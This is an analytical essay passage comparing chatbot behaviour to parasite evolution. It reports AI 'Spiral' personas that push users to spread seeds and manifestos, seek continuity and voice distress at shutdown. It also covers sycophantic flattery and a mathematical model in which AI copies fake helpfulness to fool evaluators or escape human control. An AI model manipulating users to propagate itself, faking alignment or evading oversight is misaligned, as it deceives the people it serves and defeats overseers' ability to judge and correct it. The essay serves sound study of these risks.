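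In this translation, α covers only harm that ends the relationship. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit a good job, and the person never blames the chatbot, the formula sets no limit on that harm. Losing a user also doesn't remove a copy of the model, because the firm decides how many copies to run. *Death is overrated* suggests that virulence may hurt the parasite through detection as well as through the host's death. That fits chatbots better. OpenAI withdrew HH, the flattering variant of GPT-4o, because people noticed the flattery, even though it still had users.

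### Doubts about the trade-off

The trade-off between spread and harm is an assumption, and it doesn't hold for every parasite. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* points out that if a virus could change the two separately, it could spread faster and do less harm. Biologists assume that it can't, because the same multiplication inside the host causes both the spread and the damage.

Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of this link. A chatbot can win users by being useful. De Freitas and colleagues also found that, in companion apps, the trick that holds attention longest is not necessarily the one that puts people off most.

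The shape of the trade-off matters as much as its existence. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* explains that intermediate harm is best for the parasite only if transmission levels off as harm increases. If transmission instead rises with the square of harm (α), then α²/(m + α) keeps growing, and the parasite does best by being as harmful as possible. Few studies have measured this shape, and nobody seems to have measured it for chatbots.

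Some experiments support the idea that dependence on a host favors less harm. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* found that a virus became less harmful when it passed from parent plants to their offspring and so could spread only if its host reproduced. The host plants also became more resistant, so harm depends on both the virus and the host.

### Personas that ask people to spread them

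Firms choose which models to copy, but users decide whether to pass on the text that calls up a persona, so personas are a better place than commercial models to look for something like parasite evolution. Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes chatbot characters that seemed to persuade people to create more characters like them. Lopez called them "Spiral Personas" because they talked so much about spirals, along with recursion and their own consciousness.

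In a typical case, a user reported in April 2025 that their chatbot had "awakened", often after they used a prompt they found online. In May they began posting long manifestos written by the persona, and by June the user and persona had a project. Some users shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", files that let a particular persona return in a new conversation or another model. Many started online communities or campaigned for AI rights, and some wrote manifestos that they hoped would end up in the training data of later models. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they produced the intended kind of persona about half the time.

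Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. She thought GPT-4o's late-March update was a likelier cause than the more notorious release a month later. In *Spiralware*, Pollak also links the increase to GPT-4o's sycophancy, and to an update that let ChatGPT remember past conversations.

Lopez gathered the cases by reading through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. This method finds people whose personas got them to post but misses anyone who talked to a similar persona in private, so it can't show how often such personas try to spread. She also had few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot first suggested a project.

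The evidence of harm is even weaker. Lopez considered most of the cases parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but she thought many were benign and one had prevented a suicide. She had no comparison group. People with an interest in mysticism or a history of mental illness were overrepresented, and they may already have held similar beliefs.

One commenter objected that the users' behavior can be explained without a parasite, since people who believed that a conscious being was trapped in a chatbot and needed help might well post its messages. The commenter compared calling this infection to describing Christianity as a strange text that makes people build churches, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Lopez replied that people can act from altruism and still serve a parasite, just as an infected ant might feel happy about climbing.

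Both views have merit. Host manipulation can occur even when the host is willing, so the users' good motives don't rule it out. But to predict which personas will spread, we need to know why people pass them on, and the main reason may be that they believe the persona is conscious.

### Predictions by route of transmission

*Persona Parasitology*, published in February 2026, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict about these personas. Lopez had treated the persona as the thing that acts and the language model as its environment, but the essay treats the underlying pattern of text and ideas as the parasite. A footnote compares the pattern to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way, because both can arise spontaneously and then spread. A persona's distress about being shut down, whether or not it is real, could help the pattern spread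 because people may pity the persona and pass it on.

The essay applies the trade-off to four ways in which a pattern could spread:

| Route | What has to keep working for the pattern to spread | Predicted harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | The user, for weeks or months | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
| A user who recruits others online | The user, until they have posted | Higher, though people may distrust someone who seems unwell |
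| Text that later models learn from | Only the text | Potentially the highest |
| Messages between AI systems | The AI systems | No selection against harming people |

The essay predicts that separate strains will develop, each suited to one route of transmission. These strains should keep the behaviors that help them spread, such as seeking continuity and sharing seeds, while spirals and other decorative features change. If firms try to suppress the personas, subtler versions should appear within months. The essay also predicts, more tentatively, many mild cases of harm and some severe ones, with fewer in between.

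The prediction about training data has the weakest basis in biology. A parasite that survives outside its host should be able to do the host more harm and still spread, but *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* found no common relationship between virulence and transmission in 22 studies of such parasites. An uploaded pattern also spreads only if a firm trains on it, and the firm can filter it out before training.

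### How the predictions have fared

According to *Persona Parasitology*, if the personas still had the same imagery, behavior and kind of user by late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Finding individual personas that spread by several routes would count against the usefulness of the comparison.

The evidence so far is thin but mostly unfavorable. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, August 2026) still described a quasi-religious belief about AI consciousness and rights. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, September 2026) summarized a report by The Verge about a mystical "Spiral", AI rights and a duty to spread the word. Lopez had found the same themes a year earlier. But both articles rely on her research, much of it about cases from 2025, so they could easily have missed newer and less obvious strains.

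The routes also seem to mix. Lopez's pairs often combined several kinds of project, sharing seeds while also running a community or writing for future training data. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, CivAI found that users moved personas from GPT-4o to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, and that about 30 percent of the personas CivAI tracked went on to organize some kind of project. Testing the main prediction requires a comparison of harm by route, which nobody has published.

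AI systems that talk to one another may have produced something new. NPR (2026) reported that bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI, had formed a religion called Crustafarianism. Its name has nothing to do with spirals, and there is no sign that it descends from the earlier personas. But the bots' makers can give them personalities, so the religion may not have come from the bots alone. In experiments, *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that some AI agents pass self-spreading ideas on to others, while at least one model refuses to do so at all.

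A more basic problem is that the personas may not need to spread to become common. TechRepublic reports that Lopez brought out similar behavior in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its training data ended in August 2024, before the wave began, so it can't have learned the pattern from the manifestos of 2025. Language models may share a tendency toward this kind of talk because they learned from similar text, and GPT-4o may just have shown it more readily.

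Suppose that GPT-4o directly started 1,000 cases and that each case led to an average of 0.2 more. Transmission would add 200 cases, then 40, then 8 and so on, bringing the total to 1,250. Four fifths of the cases would have come directly from the model, and new ones would nearly stop if OpenAI withdrew it. If each case instead led to more than one other, the personas could keep spreading through other models.

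The history looks more like the first possibility. Lopez noticed a marked slowdown in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, though some new cases still appeared. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* wrote that new cases seemed to have stopped appearing at scale once the model was gone. Brinsa adds that many accounts devoted to the Spiral drew little or no response. According to the headline of Loupia's article, however, the belief is gaining followers. The article cites Lopez's count of about 10,000 cases across five platforms in 2025, but a count for one year can't show a trend.

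### Patterns that people and models can redesign

A person or a language model can study a prompt's hosts and rewrite the prompt, but a virus can't rewrite itself this way. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, one reader argued that this difference undermines many of its predictions, because AI systems can improve a message directly by predicting how people will respond. Another suggested that a capable system might use parasitic tactics only when they suited its goals. Neither process would have to follow the trade-off that parasites face.

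The reply was that planning and selection often work together. People improved how they prepared food over many generations, mostly without knowing why the better methods worked. Individuals had ideas, but the methods that survived were the ones others copied. Similarly, any one AI system may foresee only a few of the traits that make a persona spread, and the others may come from trial and error across many users.

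This seems right, since Lopez found that pairs deliberately designed and tested their seeds before sharing them. But it makes the comparison with parasites harder to test. Somebody could rewrite a strain and move it from one route to another in a day, so mixed routes might show that people are redesigning the patterns rather than that selection is weak. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by collecting successive versions of the same seed. Selection without foresight should leave many small changes, most of them useless, while a designer can make one large change to get around a particular obstacle, such as a new filter.

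### When helping people brings more copies

Besides limiting harm, dependence on people could favor active help if people choose which AI systems to keep. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this possibility mathematically. Its central idea is that helping people can work like insurance for a lineage.

In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage consists of many running copies that share weights and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a share f of the copies, called aligned, spend part of their resources, c, on a service to people. The others, called self-directed, put everything into making more copies, so helping people always leaves fewer resources for copying. With probability p, a problem such as a flaw in the shared weights or a power failure then affects the whole lineage at once. People restore aligned copies with probability s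 and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s.

Selection favors the lineage with the highest average growth, measured in logarithms because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next. If people offer only restoration, this average is

p log[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[g(1 − fc)]

The first part covers cycles with a failure, and the second covers normal cycles. H is the number of copies that human restoration adds for each copy restored, A is the number the lineage can recover by itself, and g is the number a self-directed copy leaves in a normal cycle. A larger f helps after a failure but slows growth in normal cycles.

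In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures happen in 5 percent of cycles, helping uses 10 percent of a copy's resources, people restore only aligned copies, and the lineage can't recover on its own. The best share of aligned copies is then p/c, the failure rate divided by the fraction of resources used for helping, which is one half. Over 20 cycles with one failure, with g equal to 2 and H equal to 1, a lineage in which half the copies help ends up about 1.4 times as large as one in which all of them help. It loses half its copies in the failure but grows faster in the other 19 cycles. It also ends up about 2.3 times as large as a lineage in which only a tenth help. A lineage in which none help disappears at the first failure.

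People's general prosperity wouldn't have this effect. If helpful AI makes people richer and they buy more computers for every lineage, the self-directed lineages gain just as much without paying for the help. People have to favor the systems that helped them, and the lineage has to need their favor. Lo and Zhao derive a threshold for each requirement:

| | Failures in 2% of cycles | Failures in 5% of cycles |
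|---|---|---|
| Best share of aligned copies, in ideal conditions | 20% | 50% |
| Lowest s that favors any help, if the lineage can't recover alone | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Ratio A/H at which help ends, even if people never make a mistake | 0.20 | 0.53 |

These figures come from the formulas with the cost set at 10 percent. When failures are rare, people must be very accurate, and a lineage gains nothing by helping once it can restore itself a fifth as well as people can.

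Rewards in normal times can change this. If people give helpful copies enough extra resources to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favors a lineage in which every copy helps. If people always judge correctly which copies are helpful, the reward only has to equal that loss. If they reward helpful copies 75 percent of the time and self-directed ones 25 percent of the time, the reward has to be twice the loss.

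Lo and Zhao also show how both requirements could fail over time. A lineage may do better by putting resources into its own recovery than by earning people's help. Even if it doesn't, a growing number of AI copies may have to share a limited amount of human assistance. Judging which systems deserve support takes effort, and people can benefit from others' judgments without making that effort themselves. Selection may also favor some help to people, but too little for them to thrive.

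### Help and the appearance of help

People can punish self-directed systems as well as reward helpful ones, but heavier punishment doesn't always produce more help. Lo and Zhao add two other kinds of AI to their model, one that gives up some growth to look aligned and one that gives up some growth to copy itself outside human control. In their example, real help reduces a copy's growth by 10 percent, looking helpful reduces it by 15 percent and escaping control reduces it by 20 percent. Human evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time, and a copy they judge self-directed loses a fraction of its growth as a penalty.

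Genuinely helpful copies grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Below that range, openly self-directed copies grow fastest. Above it, copies that fake helpfulness do, because evaluators sometimes punish a helpful copy by mistake but never punish a convincing fake. With a penalty of 90 percent, a faking lineage keeps 85 percent of its maximum growth and a helpful one keeps about 82 percent.

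Flattery could make this problem worse. Praising a weak business plan takes no more effort than finding its faults, and probably less. If looking helpful takes less effort than being helpful, then no penalty in Lo and Zhao's model makes real help the best strategy.

The model also assumes that a fake fools the evaluators who decide on penalties, but that people recognize it as fake when they later decide what to restore. Flattery may fool people both times, as it may have fooled some of the users who campaigned for GPT-4o's return.

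### Which assumptions fit present models

Copies of a present model share the same weights, so one flaw can affect every copy, as it did with HH. Commercial models depend on firms to store and run them, so A is probably close to zero for now. By Lo and Zhao's reasoning, this is the best time for people's choices to favor help.

Restoration fits the model less well. In the model, people restore individual copies that helped them, and self-directed copies in the same lineage may be lost. A firm restores a file of weights, which brings back the AI's good and bad behavior together. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the copies that had given someone useful advice gained no advantage over those that had encouraged a delusion. Lo and Zhao note that if all the copies in a lineage acted alike in each cycle, a mixture of helpful and self-directed behavior would lose its advantage, and the best policy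 would be to help always or never.

The assumption that help slows growth may be too pessimistic for commercial products. A model that writes good code earns money for its maker, which can spend it on more copies. Customers can often check such work, so real help may well add more to growth than it takes away. Selection may then favor help even without any failures or rescues.

Personal advice is different, because people may reward advice that harms them. Lo and Zhao assume that s is at least one half, meaning that people favor helpful copies or, at worst, choose at random. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants preferred flattering answers that made them less willing to repair a relationship. If people generally did this, s would be below one half for such advice, and helping them would reduce the number of copies a lineage makes in both good times and bad.

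Selection of this kind would also be slow. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of the period after human control ends, a population typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to its best level of help. Even at four cycles a year, that is at least 150 years. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. Over the next few years, a change in how firms train their models could easily outweigh this kind of selection.
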